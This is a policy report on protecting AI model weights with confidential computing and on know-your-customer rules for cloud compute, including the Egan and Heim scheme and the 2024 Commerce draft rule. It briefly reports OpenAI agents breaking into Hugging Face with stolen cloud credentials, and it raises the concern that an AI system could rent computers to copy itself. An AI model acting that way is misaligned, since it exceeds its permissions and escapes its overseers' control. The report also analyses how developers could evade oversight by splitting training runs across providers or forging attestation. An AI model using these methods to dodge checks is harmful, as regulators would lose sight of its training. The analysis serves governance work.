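1. The developer encrypts the weights with a data key and uploads the encrypted file to the provider's storage. It then encrypts the data key with a second key, which stays on a key server.
2. The provider starts a server in confidential mode and loads a small program that can decrypt and run models. The program contains no secrets.
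3. Inside the TEE, the program creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private. The hardware signs a report containing the software's hashes and the public key.
4. The program sends the report and the encrypted data key to the key server, which checks the signature and the hashes.
5. If both are correct, the key server decrypts the data key, encrypts it again with the temporary public key and sends it back. Anyone watching the provider's network sees only scrambled data, because the private key never leaves the TEE.
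6. The program recovers the data key and decrypts the weights.

On Nvidia's system, the weights must still move from the processor to the GPU. The two chips agree on a separate session key, and the processor encrypts the weights again with that key before sending them. The developer's own key therefore goes no further than the processor. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe a design in which the key goes directly to the GPU and the processor only passes along data it cannot read.

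The program in the TEE could leak the weights, so the developer has to inspect it. Checking the source code is not enough, because whoever builds the program could add code that isn't in the source. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that each party build it separately and compare the results. The developer also has to withdraw approval from old versions with known flaws, or an attacker could start one and get the key.

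### Who runs the key server

The easiest choice is the provider's own key service, which may already be able to check attestation reports. But then the provider holds both the encrypted weights and the means to decrypt them. A thief with a stolen administrator account could also edit the access rules and decrypt the weights.

A developer can avoid this by running the key server on its own machine, but it then has to build and defend a system that checks attestation reports correctly. It can also put the key server inside the TEE, so that the key never leaves the TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic think RAND's two highest security levels effectively require this, but it is hard to do with some current TEEs because they have no permanent storage. For the most dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key server offline except when a machine needs to load the weights.

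### What Nvidia's chips protect

The H100, from Nvidia's Hopper generation, was the first GPU to support confidential computing. Nvidia requires it to be paired with a CPU that has AMD's or Intel's confidential computing protection. In the newer Blackwell generation, servers with B200 or B300 chips also encrypt traffic among up to eight GPUs over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection (Nvidia). The latest generation, Rubin, extends this to a full rack. VentureBeat reports that the Vera Rubin NVL72 encrypts every connection among its 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs.

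Published accounts disagree about whether model weights are encrypted in the GPU's own memory. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, write that they stay encrypted, while Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe them as unencrypted but isolated. The difference matters mainly for attacks that tamper with the chip itself.

Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model* says the protection should keep the weights from anyone with administrative control of the server, storage or network, including data center and support staff. It says the protection does not cover flaws in the customer's own software, a dishonest administrator of the key server, physical attacks, or side channels (indirect clues such as timing). The provider can still switch the machine off.

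### The cost in speed

Asad and Grunseid ran the same jobs with protection on and off, on one server with eight B200 GPUs and Intel processors. The table shows the loss in output per second for serving and how much longer each step took for training.

| Job | GPUs | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Serving a 229-billion-weight model, long answers | 4 | 1.5% |
| The same | 8 | About 3% |
| The same, short answers | 8 | 14% |
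| Serving an 8-billion-weight model with unmodified software | 1 | 34–39% |
| Training a 41-billion-weight model with 16-bit numbers | 8 | 13% |
| The same with 8-bit numbers | 8 | 24% |
| Training a 43-billion-weight model that uses only some of its weights at a time | 8 | 11% |

The long answers were 2,048 tokens (pieces of words) and the short ones 256, with 32 requests running at once.

GPUs calculate almost exactly as fast in confidential mode as they do without it. Most of the delay comes from communication between chips. Each command from the processor to a GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer. In a test on a 9-billion-weight model, the serving software sent about 185 commands for each step of generating text, which added 2.3 milliseconds to a step that had taken 4.5. Bundling the commands removes nearly all of this added time.

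Another cause of the 34 to 39 percent loss was that the software made the GPU wait after each token for the processor to collect the result before starting on the next one. Fixing this mostly reduced the slowdown on a single GPU to around 1 percent. Better software cannot remove the slowdown from encrypting traffic between GPUs, which accounts for most of the training figures.

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a vendor of confidential computing, so they have an interest in showing a small slowdown, but they also published their bad results and the settings that produced them. Nvidia reports up to 98 percent of normal speed for serving, which is consistent with Asad and Grunseid's best results. A customer using standard software could see a much larger slowdown.

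Results on the older H100 also depend on the job. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025) covers a server that repeatedly swapped one model for another. According to a summary in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026), the swaps were slower and throughput was lower with protection on. This is expected because every swap sends a whole model over the encrypted path.

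### Training across thousands of chips

Training a frontier model takes far more than eight GPUs. In a large run, network adapters normally copy results directly from the memory of a GPU in one server to that of a GPU in another. Asad and Grunseid report that confidential mode blocks this direct route on the system they tested, so the data has to go through the CPUs at both ends.

In Asad and Grunseid's tests, the encrypted path between a processor and a GPU carried about 10 gigabytes per second. Each GPU in the K2-Horizon training servers had a network adapter that could carry 400 gigabits, or 50 gigabytes, per second. On similar hardware, confidential mode would therefore cut the connection between servers to about a fifth of its normal speed at best. Asad and Grunseid did not measure training across servers, so the effect on a whole run is uncertain, but it could leave many expensive chips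 idle.

A standard called TDISP should eventually fix this by letting the network adapter join the TEE, which would restore the direct route. In June 2026, the necessary hardware and driver support was not yet available for the system that Asad and Grunseid tested.

Rubin helps by making the protected group nine times larger. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* quotes Nvidia as promising in a briefing to protect training data as well as finished models. Nvidia lists the rack as in full production. One rack may be enough to adapt an existing model to new data, but a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would need almost 1,400. Nvidia describes the protected area as a single rack, so the developer would have to protect traffic between racks in some other way.

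No developer appears to have publicly reported a frontier training run done entirely with confidential computing. Nvidia promotes the technology mainly for running and fine-tuning models (Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions*).

For now, a developer could train on tightly secured servers, then encrypt the finished weights and destroy the unencrypted copies, an option that Pattern Labs and Anthropic mention. The weights would still be exposed during the months of training, including in every checkpoint that the developer had not itself encrypted.

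### Who uses it

Anthropic published its own design for serving Claude, *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, alongside the joint paper. The design is meant to work even with AI chips that do not fully support confidential computing. Only a small program, the "trusted loader", can decrypt the weights. It runs in a separate virtual machine, and the rest of the serving software sends it requests as if it were a chip. This lets engineers change most of the software without putting the weights at risk. The loader accepts only code that several engineers have reviewed.

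Anthropic described the work as early research and had not yet worked out how to share encrypted memory between the processor and the AI chip. Until then, it planned to rely on its compute providers for physical security and for the hypervisor that keeps the loader separate. That leaves a large gap in a design meant to protect weights on other companies' machines. The design would not have addressed Habryka's complaint, because a host whose executives wanted the weights would control both the building and the hypervisor.

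Commercial use has moved faster, mostly for serving models. In September 2026, the Canadian developer Cohere added encryption to Model Vault, which runs models for businesses. Model Vault uses protected virtual machines and an Intel attestation service (Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer*). Cohere aims to prevent both itself and the cloud provider from reading a customer's questions or the answers, and it plans to publish the serving software so that outsiders can check this. Apple is extending its Private Cloud Compute system to Nvidia GPUs on Google Cloud (Nvidia). SpaceXAI and Dell use confidential computing to protect SpaceXAI's weights on business customers' premises.

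On October 21, 2026, Nvidia announced Confidential Bare Metal, a version of confidential computing aimed at frontier developers. It lets a developer run and verify a whole rented server itself, without the provider's software inside the protected area. According to 新浪网's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), Google Cloud is adding support on its servers with GB300 chips. CoreWeave, Microsoft Azure, Nebius and Nscale also support Nvidia's confidential computing in some form. Confidential Bare Metal suits frontier developers because they often rent bare-metal clusters, but it doesn't cover the Trainium and TPU chips that Anthropic uses heavily. On Amazon's machines, Anthropic depends on Nitro instead.

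### Attackers who can touch the server

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that defeat these protections on a server the attacker can physically reach. WireTap and Battering RAM worked only on machines with DDR4, an older type of memory. TEE.fail, published in late October, works on machines with the newer DDR5, so it affects Intel's and AMD's latest protections. SecurityWeek quotes the researchers as saying that TEE.fail also breaks attestation for Nvidia's GPUs, which relies on the processor's protected virtual machine.

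TEE.fail is a cheap and fairly simple attack, but it requires both physical access to the server and control of its operating system (Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025)). Most criminals would find it difficult to get both. A provider's own staff could have both, and confidential computing is supposed to keep them out.

Intel and AMD replied that their products do not promise to stop physical attacks. Intel (2025) said that TEE.fail did not change its position, and AMD said it did not plan to provide a fix. The Hacker News (2025) found no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside research. The chipmakers' position matches their documentation but fits poorly with some of the marketing. In its post about Apple, Nvidia writes that "no one, not even the system's builders" can look at users' data, but its threat model excludes physical attacks.

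Breaking attestation is probably worse than reading one server's memory. An attacker who could forge a convincing report might get the key server to send the data key to an unprotected machine. If the key server accepted any genuine Intel or AMD chip, that machine might not have to be in the provider's building. A developer could reduce this danger by releasing keys only to machines it knows are in a guarded data center.

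The security company OPAQUE has proposed an open standard for tying model weights to approved hardware. The standard is at an early stage, and its public demonstration used synthetic evidence rather than evidence from real chips (Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*).

RAND's recommendations for SL4 and SL5 call for a TEE that protects against physical attacks. Intel and AMD explicitly do not promise this, so a developer could not reach those levels just by turning on confidential mode. It would also need strong physical security, which the provider would have to supply on rented machines.

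### Which duties are left to the provider

When confidential computing works as intended, the customer no longer has to trust the provider's administrators or the hypervisor to keep the weights secret. A thief who used stolen credentials to reach the customer's storage, as the Capital One intruder did, would get only encrypted files unless those credentials also gave access to the key server.

Some of this work moves to the developer, which has to protect the key server and approve every version of the software. The provider can't easily help find mistakes inside a TEE, since it can't see what the customer is doing there. The chipmaker also becomes responsible for the signing keys behind attestation. If those keys leak, customers can no longer tell a protected machine from a fake one.

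The provider still has to control who enters the building, vet the technicians who repair the servers, prevent tampering, install firmware updates and keep the machines running. TEE.fail makes physical security more important, because an intruder who reaches a server may be able to defeat confidential computing. The developer's contract should therefore specify who may open a server that holds its weights and how quickly the provider must report any sign of tampering.

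## The Egan and Heim proposal for customer checks on large compute rentals

In 2023, US cloud companies had no duty to verify the identity of customers who rented advanced AI chips. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the US government require such checks for the largest rentals. They wanted to close a gap in export controls, which restricted sales of advanced chips to China but not their rental over a network. They also wanted the government to learn earlier who was training powerful models, including inside the United States.

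Egan and Heim preferred checks to a ban on Chinese customers. The United States cannot recall a chip after exporting it, but a cloud provider can see how much computing a customer uses and cut it off at any time. They also worried that a ban would push Chinese companies toward other suppliers that the US government could not monitor.

### Which customers the checks cover

The scheme applies to any customer whose rented computing passes a threshold, measured in total operations. Egan and Heim suggested initially setting the threshold at the amount of computing used to train the leading models of the time, such as GPT-4. They gave no number, but outside estimates put GPT-4 at roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations. In the same month, October 2023, President Biden's executive order on AI set a higher threshold of 10²⁶ for reporting training runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but 10²⁶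 is still a common reference point and appears in California's SB 53.

Egan and Heim expected the compute threshold to change. Better algorithms let a developer train an equally capable model with fewer operations, which is a reason to lower the threshold. The government could raise it if society gets better at coping with powerful models.

Providers bill by the chip-hour, so they can estimate from invoices how much computing each customer has used. Egan and Heim suggest warning customers when they reach 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. A customer who reaches 100 percent without passing the check would lose access. Egan and Heim expect few borderline cases because most customers use far less computing than a frontier developer. A developer that needs thousands of chips also usually has to negotiate with a sales team.

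The running total of operations includes experiments and failed runs. According to Egan and Heim, a developer may use two to four times as many operations in total as in the final training run, so a threshold on rentals covers somewhat smaller developers than the same threshold on models.

### What the provider verifies, records and reports

A company above the threshold has to give the provider its registered name and address, proof of incorporation, tax number, and a list of directors and senior managers. The provider also identifies the beneficial owners, meaning the people who control the company or own at least 25 percent of it. It records their birth dates, nationalities, home addresses and official ID numbers, and checks what it can against government registries. The customer explains in general terms what the computing is for. If the customer rents any of the computing to others,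 the provider checks them too.

The provider keeps monitoring the customer after the first check. It looks for orders that are too large for the stated project and for usage that doesn't fit the stated purpose, as when a company said it would run a finished model but seems to be training a new one.

Most of these records stay with the provider, which reports a customer to the government only if the customer fits a "high-risk" profile. Possible signs include being on a US sanctions list or the Entity List (foreign organizations that need a license to receive controlled US technology), strong ties to a country of concern, funding from an unclear source, and a request for much more computing than today's leading models need. The last sign could lead a provider to report an honest American company. Egan and Heim intended this because they wanted the government to have early warning of sudden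 advances.

Egan and Heim also thought providers should confirm that each customer is a real legal entity, so that an AI system could not rent computers to copy itself. This check would help only if the system opened its own account. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 used stolen cloud credentials instead.

### What the government does in return

Egan and Heim propose a new unit in the Commerce Department to set the threshold, define the high-risk profiles and help providers understand the rules. The department would also work with the antitrust authorities on guidance that lets rival cloud companies share information about suspicious customers without breaking competition law.

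The unit would need powers to investigate providers, fine them, and order them to stop serving a customer. Egan and Heim base this on the history of banking. US banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports. Egan and Heim also suggest paying whistleblowers, as the US government does for money laundering.

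Egan and Heim cited President Trump's 2021 executive order on identity checks for cloud accounts as legal authority. The Commerce Department used the same order for its 2024 draft rule. Egan and Heim suggested simple checks for every account and a full investigation only above the threshold.

### Four roles for cloud providers

In 2024, Egan and Heim developed the idea further with six other researchers. They describe four roles that a provider could have in AI regulation and judge how feasible each was at the time.

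| Role | What the provider does | Feasibility in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Securing | Protects the customer's weights, data and algorithms | Good enough against opportunistic attackers, but not against well-funded experts |
| Record-keeping | Keeps information on customers and their usage | Providers already do most of it |
| Verifying | Checks who the customer is, what kind of work it runs and how much computing it uses | Probably feasible, except for details of code and data |
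| Enforcing | Limits or cuts off customers who break the rules | Easy for a whole account, not yet possible for one particular model |

A provider acting as a record-keeper may store usage data until an investigator asks for it, while one acting as a verifier compares the data with what the customer has declared. If a developer claims to be training several small models, for example, the verifier checks whether the usage fits that claim or looks more like one large run.

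A provider acting as an enforcer could refuse to start a large run until the developer proves that it has notified the government. One problem is that providers depend on their largest customers for revenue and sometimes own shares in them. Heim and colleagues recognize that close ties create "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting". They suggest outside scrutiny, whistleblower schemes and perhaps licenses for providers.

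### What a provider can see without reading customer data

Providers already collect a lot of technical information to bill customers and keep machines working. The table shows what Heim and colleagues think this information could reveal about a customer's work.

| Information | What it helps to show | How a customer could hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Type and number of chips, and hours of use | The most computing the customer could have done | Almost impossible on one account, because the bill depends on it |
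| Power use | Whether the chips are busy, and how steadily | By wasting computing power |
| Traffic between servers | Whether they are working on the same job | By using a less efficient training method |
| Traffic to and from the internet | Whether the machines are answering users | By sending extra traffic |
| Activity of chip cores and memory | Whether the work looks like training | By wasting computing power |
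| Code and training data | Exactly what the customer is doing | Providers do not normally look at it |

A large training run has a recognizable pattern. Tens of thousands of chips stay busy at a fairly constant rate for weeks, exchange data in regular bursts, and have little contact with the internet. A service that answers users' questions, by contrast, is busier at some times than others and constantly receives and sends data.

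Heim and colleagues cite a study in which software sorted AI jobs into ten kinds of model with 95 percent accuracy, using measurements from a collection of more than 3,000 jobs at MIT. The result is promising, but finding a frontier training run is a different task. Researchers also produced most data of this kind by running the jobs themselves on a few types of machine, so it probably varied less than data from real customers' jobs would.

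Even if the software is 95 percent accurate, it could produce too many false alarms. If a provider examines 1,000 large jobs and 10 are frontier training runs, the software would correctly flag 9 or 10 of those runs and wrongly flag about 50 other jobs. Heim and colleagues therefore recommend that providers ask customers what they are running, use the software to check the answers, and investigate doubtful cases before reporting anyone.

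Two things make this harder in 2026. Frontier developers often rent bare-metal servers, where the provider has difficulty measuring what happens inside the chips. Developers also now follow the first stage of training, in which a model learns from text, with a lot of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. During much of that second stage the model is generating answers, so from outside the workload can look like a service for users. The studies that Heim and colleagues cite predate this change, and a classifier built on them would probably do worse today.

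### Counting the operations

Heim and colleagues use the term "compute accounting" for estimating a customer's total operations. This is easier than identifying the type of work because the provider can start from its invoices.

If a training run achieves 40 percent of an H100's peak 16-bit speed, each chip performs 989 trillion operations per second × 0.4 × 3,600 seconds, or about 1.42 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour. A run of 10²⁶ operations therefore takes about 70 million chip-hours, or 146 days on 20,000 chips. The provider would also see a steady power draw of about 25 megawatts, based on the 1,275 watts per chip that Epoch AI assumes for H100 servers.

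Heim and colleagues give a much higher figure of around 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34 percent of full speed. That seems to be a mistake, because those chips would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations. About 38,000 would be enough to reach 10²⁶.

The provider knows the number of chips and the hours exactly, but has to estimate the speed. At full speed, the same 20,000 chips would perform 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations in 146 days, so the upper limit calculated from the invoice alone is two and a half times the actual total. Power use and network traffic can narrow the range. The chips' built-in counters are more precise, if the provider can read them.

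The format of the numbers also affects the result. An H100 works twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so a developer that switched entirely to 8-bit would need only 35 million chip-hours for 10²⁶ operations. A provider that assumed 16-bit arithmetic would count only half of those operations. A regulator could avoid this error by setting the threshold in chip-hours for each type of chip, based on the fastest format that developers train with.

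### Splitting a run among ten providers

Bank customers sometimes split a large cash transaction to stay below the $10,000 at which US banks must report it, a crime called structuring. An AI developer could similarly divide a training run among several cloud companies. The table shows what each company would see if they all worked on the 10²⁶ run at once for 146 days.

| Providers | Chips at each | Chip-hours at each | Power at each | Share of a 10²⁶ threshold | Warnings at each |
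|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 70 million | 25 MW | 100% | Both |
| 2 | 10,000 | 35 million | 13 MW | 50% | The first, on the last day |
| 3 | 6,700 | 23 million | 8.5 MW | 33% | None |
| 10 | 2,000 | 7 million | 2.5 MW | 10% | None |

A customer who split the rental among ten providers would look like a fairly ordinary business customer to each one. Each order would still be about four times larger than the biggest Capacity Block that AWS sells, so the customer would probably have to speak to a salesperson. But no provider's own records would show the nine similar contracts elsewhere.

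Heim and colleagues reply that splitting a training run among providers to stay below the threshold would be very difficult for the most advanced models. They assumed that each new generation would need about ten times as much computing as the last. If the threshold were just above the current generation, a developer would have to divide the next one among more than ten providers, and few companies have enough chips. The argument was reasonable in 2024, but the assumption has not held up well. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* points out that GPT-5 broke the pattern of ever larger first-stage training. If a new model needs only slightly more than 10²⁶ operations, three providers are enough to avoid every warning. Developers can also now choose from dozens of smaller cloud companies.

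Splitting a run across providers slows it down, because the chips normally exchange results after every step, and a step usually takes seconds. For a model with a trillion weights, one exchange could involve 2 terabytes of data, which would take 27 minutes over a 10-gigabit connection and 40 seconds over a 400-gigabit one. Researchers are working on methods that exchange results less often, which would make splitting more practical.

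A developer could avoid these delays by using the providers one after another. It would rent 20,000 chips from the first for about 15 days, save a checkpoint, and continue at the second. Copying a 14-terabyte checkpoint over a 10-gigabit connection takes only about three hours. Each provider would again see 10 percent of the threshold. Heim and colleagues address this version well by looking at the rate of use as well as the total. Under their approach, a provider would check anyone who rents a cluster large enough to reach the threshold within a few months, even if the contract lasts only two weeks.

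Providers would have to compare customer lists to catch a training run spread over many small clusters. Egan and Heim suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the names that appear on both their lists without showing each other the rest. It would work well against a developer that used its own name everywhere. If the developer rented through ten companies, the providers would have to match those companies' owners instead.

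### Shell companies and developers with their own chips

Egan and Heim hoped that a US rule due to begin in January 2024 would help with shell companies. The rule required most companies to tell the Treasury Department who ultimately owned them. But in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, so a provider that wants to know who is behind a Delaware company can no longer rely on that rule.

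Providers could still investigate large customers themselves. Heim and colleagues compare this to the "enhanced" checks that banks make on risky clients, which can include commissioning intelligence reports. Such checks are affordable when a rental costs tens of millions of dollars, but less so for one costing a tenth as much. Lowering the threshold or splitting a training run ten ways therefore also makes shell companies harder to detect.

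The scheme has a larger gap for developers that own their chips. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, Google and Meta together own roughly a third of the world's AI computing power. When Google trains a Gemini model in its own data center, no independent provider can check the company. Egan and Heim wanted such companies to monitor themselves and keep the same records. Heim and colleagues add direct inspections by the regulator and a registry of advanced chip owners.

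A newer proposal relies on the developer's records instead. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest that every AI company log the type of work, the model and the user for all its chip-hours, and that independent auditors check the logs. This would cover both owned and rented chips, and an auditor inside the company could see much more than a cloud provider can. Dean and Larsen concede that a basic version would be too easy to cheat, but think extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried hard to cheat. The proposal would be most useful for known developers, because a customer that hides its identity from cloud providers would not agree to an audit.

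### Privacy and cost

Customer checks at this scale mostly affect companies, which have weaker privacy rights than individuals. But the provider also has to store the home addresses and ID numbers of directors and owners, which are a target for thieves. A provider that protects its customers' models badly, as some of the small clouds in SemiAnalysis's tests did, would probably protect these identity records badly too.

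The checks could also give competitors useful information. Anthropic already worries about what its hosts learn from its computing needs, and if cloud companies shared usage data to catch structuring, more of these companies would learn about Anthropic's plans. Sharing owners' names through private set intersection is therefore better than sharing detailed usage records.

Foreign governments may also object. European courts have twice struck down agreements for sending personal data to the United States. Heim and colleagues suggest that a US provider could report a customer from an allied country to that country's own government, which might share some information with the US government. They also warn that if only one country imposes checks, customers can move to providers elsewhere.

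Egan and Heim expected the rules to cost little because they would affect only a few customers of companies like Microsoft, Google and Amazon. Banks in the United States spent an estimated $40.7 billion on fighting financial crime in 2022, but they have to watch millions of accounts, while a cloud company would check perhaps dozens of very large customers.

That argument is weaker for the smaller clouds that have grown since 2023. They can now supply thousands of chips but have fewer legal staff than Microsoft. Dishonest customers would probably go to them, so exempting them would make evasion easy. Heim and colleagues propose common standards and free software for the technical checks, which would reduce the burden. A shared service that verified a company once for many providers could reduce it further.

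### When confidential computing hides the work

Confidential computing protects model weights from the provider, but it also makes it harder for the provider to notice a forbidden training run.

The basic identity check would still work, because Egan and Heim designed it to need only the customer's identity, the chips and the hours, all of which the provider would still know. The provider could also measure the power going into the building and the amount of encrypted data passing between servers. It would lose the detailed measurements from inside the chips, so it could estimate the maximum number of operations but would often be unsure what they were for.

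Heim and colleagues think attestation, which now proves that a server is protected, could eventually also prove facts about a training run to regulators without revealing the code or data. These facts could include the number of operations or whether the developer ran a required safety test. But in 2024, one published method for verifying training data required the developer to share sensitive information, and nobody had properly tested such methods on commercial systems.

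With the TEE.fail attack, someone with physical access to a server could also forge this kind of proof. A developer renting a machine normally has no physical access to it, so a regulator might still trust the proof if the provider were honest. But a developer that owns its data center could tamper with the hardware.

### Whether compute thresholds catch frontier models

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, relays a clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning. One commenter there, Vladimir Nesov, guesses that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, still took more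 than 10²⁶ operations.

This is a serious problem for laws that apply to individual models. A threshold of 10²⁶ would miss most of the year's Claude models, at least some of which were among the best in the world when they came out. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the threshold was also why the Hugging Face break-in fell outside regulation. Pho (2026) confirms in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California's SB 53 did not cover the incident. The threshold may not be the only reason, since SB 53 also narrowly defines the incidents a developer must report.

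Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold for large developers' models to 10²⁵. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most competitors, because Anthropic believes its training is more efficient than theirs. Anthropic deserves some credit for supporting a rule likely to cover more of its own models, although the lower threshold would also cover smaller rivals.

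Kaplan's disclosure is less of a problem for customer checks, because these count all the computing a customer rents. At 40 percent of full speed, the million or so H100-equivalents that Anthropic had at the end of 2025 could perform 10²⁶ operations in about three days. Anthropic's hosts would therefore have to check it under almost any threshold, however little computing each model used.

Egan and Heim's scheme is meant to find customers that governments don't know about, rather than known developers such as Anthropic. The unknown customers have become harder to find. If Anthropic can train a leading model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, someone who stole its methods could do the same on 20,000 H100s in 73 days and reach only half of a 10²⁶ threshold. A model that needed 10²⁵ operations would take 2,000 H100s 146 days. Egan and Heim foresaw that better algorithms would require a lower threshold,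 and their original suggestion of GPT-4's level now looks better than the 10²⁶ that Biden chose.

Lowering the threshold would bring in more ordinary customers, and more still as chips improve. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Still, Epoch AI's estimates imply that the world has about 20 million H100-equivalents, so even if customers rented all of them in groups of 2,000, there would be only 10,000 customers to check. A threshold of 10²⁵ therefore seems practical for identity checks, even if it would be too low for more burdensome rules.

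Regulators could use other measures of a model's progress, but a cloud provider could not check them. Kaplan discusses pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. It may be more informative about the model than the number of operations, but only the developer knows it. The same is true of test results. A provider that cannot read its customers' data has to rely on the amount of computing they use.

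A training threshold also can't catch someone who has stolen a finished model, because even a model with a trillion weights would fit on two rented servers with eight H200 chips each.

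## The US Commerce Department's 2024 proposal for cloud customer checks

On January 29, 2024, the Commerce Department published a draft rule that would have made American cloud companies verify the identity of all their foreign customers and report those who trained large AI models. President Trump had ordered the identity checks in January 2021, on his last full day in office, because foreign hackers were attacking American targets from rented American servers.

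### From hackers to AI training

The White House's *Executive Order 13984* (2021) describes hackers who rent a server, carry out an attack, then move to another server and destroy the evidence before investigators can get records through the courts. Foreign resellers make these hackers harder to detect. O'Brien (2021), then the national security adviser, called this a "longstanding, critical, security loophole".

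The order relies on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president restrict dealings with foreigners during a declared national emergency. The order gave Commerce 180 days to propose rules, but the department took three years. In September 2021, Commerce asked for general comments and received 21.

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, added AI training to the rules Commerce had to write. Providers would have to report any foreign customer who used their machines to train a large AI model that could help with hacking. They would also have to make their foreign resellers check customers' identities and report such training. The resulting draft combines rules for every rented server with rules for a few very large training runs.

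### Which companies and customers the draft covers

The Bureau of Industry and Security's proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), applies to any "US person" that offers infrastructure as a service (IaaS). A US person is a company organized under US law (including its foreign branches), a US citizen or permanent resident, or anyone located in the United States. American resellers count as providers and have the same duties.

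The draft does not count foreign subsidiaries of American cloud companies as US providers. A subsidiary that sells access to its parent's servers abroad might still be a "foreign reseller", which the draft defines as a foreign person that uses an IaaS account to provide IaaS to others.

The proposal defines IaaS much as NIST does, and expressly includes free trials and bare-metal servers. In its commentary, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added some services not usually considered infrastructure rental: content delivery networks, which keep copies of web pages close to readers; proxy services, which relay internet traffic; and the systems that translate web addresses into numerical ones.

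The identity checks would apply however little computing a customer uses. A student in Kenya trying one small server for free would need the same kind of check as a company renting 10,000 GPUs, though the provider could investigate the company more thoroughly. Egan and Heim, by contrast, wanted full investigations only above a computing threshold.

American customers would be exempt if all their beneficial owners (the people who control the company or own at least 25 percent of it) are also US persons. This would leave out most American AI developers, whom Egan and Heim wanted to include. A French developer renting the same machines would have to go through the checks.

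### What providers collect and verify

Each provider has to write a customer identification program, a set of procedures for finding out who its customers are. Before opening an account for a foreign customer, it must collect:

- the customer's name and address, and the places from which it will use the service;
- for a company, the country whose law it is organized under and the names of its beneficial owners;
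- the means and source of payment, such as a card number or cryptocurrency wallet;
- an email address and telephone number;
- the internet addresses from which the customer logs in, with the date and time of each login.

The beneficial owners must supply the same kinds of information. The 2021 order had also called for national identification numbers, but BIS left them out after commenters persuaded it that checking them would be unnecessary and too burdensome.

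The provider then verifies the identities using documents, other methods such as checking databases, or both. It has to reach a "reasonable belief" that it knows who the customer is, and may set stricter checks for riskier accounts. For customers it can't verify, its program must specify when to refuse an account, when to allow limited use under closer monitoring, and when to close the account. The provider keeps the records for at least two years after the customer last uses or closes the account.

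These requirements would have been a substantial change for many companies. Commenters told Commerce in 2021 that providers had no uniform practice for checking customers and normally asked only for an email address and a payment method.

### Annual certification and exemptions

Every year, the provider sends Commerce a form certifying that its program meets the rule and that it has updated the program for new threats. The form describes how the provider verifies customers and how it detects hacking and large AI training runs. It also gives the number of customers, a list of all foreign resellers, and details of every foreign account whose owner the provider has not verified, including the date it will shut the account down. The provider submits similar information for each foreign reseller.

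Commerce could ask for the written program, and the company would have to supply it within ten days. Commerce could also order changes, carry out its own assessments and request an audit. Breaking the rule could cost a company $250,000 per violation (adjusted for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. For a deliberate violation, the maximum penalties would be a $1 million fine and 20 years in prison.

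Under the proposal, a provider could avoid the identity checks by showing that it has a good program against abuse. The program would have to identify and respond to warning signs, such as suspicious identity documents or unusual account activity. Commerce would also consider whether the provider helps police investigations and shares information with other providers. It could revoke an exemption at any time, and an exempt provider would still have to report large AI training runs.

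This option makes sense for fighting hackers, since a provider that quickly spots an attack may do more good than one that has collected the attacker's ID. It makes less sense for AI training, because a foreign developer breaks no law by training a model and need not behave suspiciously. The developer's identity may be the only thing that would concern the government.

### The power to restrict people and countries

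The draft also lets the commerce secretary ban or set conditions on the accounts of a foreign person who has repeatedly used American IaaS for hacking or supplied it to hackers. If a country has a significant number of such people, the secretary can restrict the accounts of anyone located there.

The secretary must first consult the State, Treasury, Defense, Justice and Homeland Security departments and the director of national intelligence. They would weigh the evidence against the harm to legitimate business and to American cloud companies. A restriction expires after 365 days unless the secretary renews it. The draft is inconsistent about when a restriction begins. The commentary puts the start at 30 days after publication, but under the regulation no provider has to act for 180 days.

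Commerce cannot use this power just because a customer is training a powerful AI model or renting chips that it could not legally import. The Remote Access Security Act is meant to address the gap on rented chips. If Commerce learned from the reports that a worrying foreign developer had begun a huge training run, it could still need some other legal authority to stop it.

### Which AI models providers would report

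A provider would have to report any transaction that could let a foreign person train a large AI model that might be useful for hacking. A model must meet two conditions to count. First, it must have the technical features of a "dual-use foundation model" or other "technical parameters of concern". A dual-use foundation model is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters, and performs well at tasks that seriously threaten security, or could easily be modified to do so. Second, it must be able to help with some part of a cyberattack, such as finding software flaws, tricking people into revealing passwords, or spreading disinformation.

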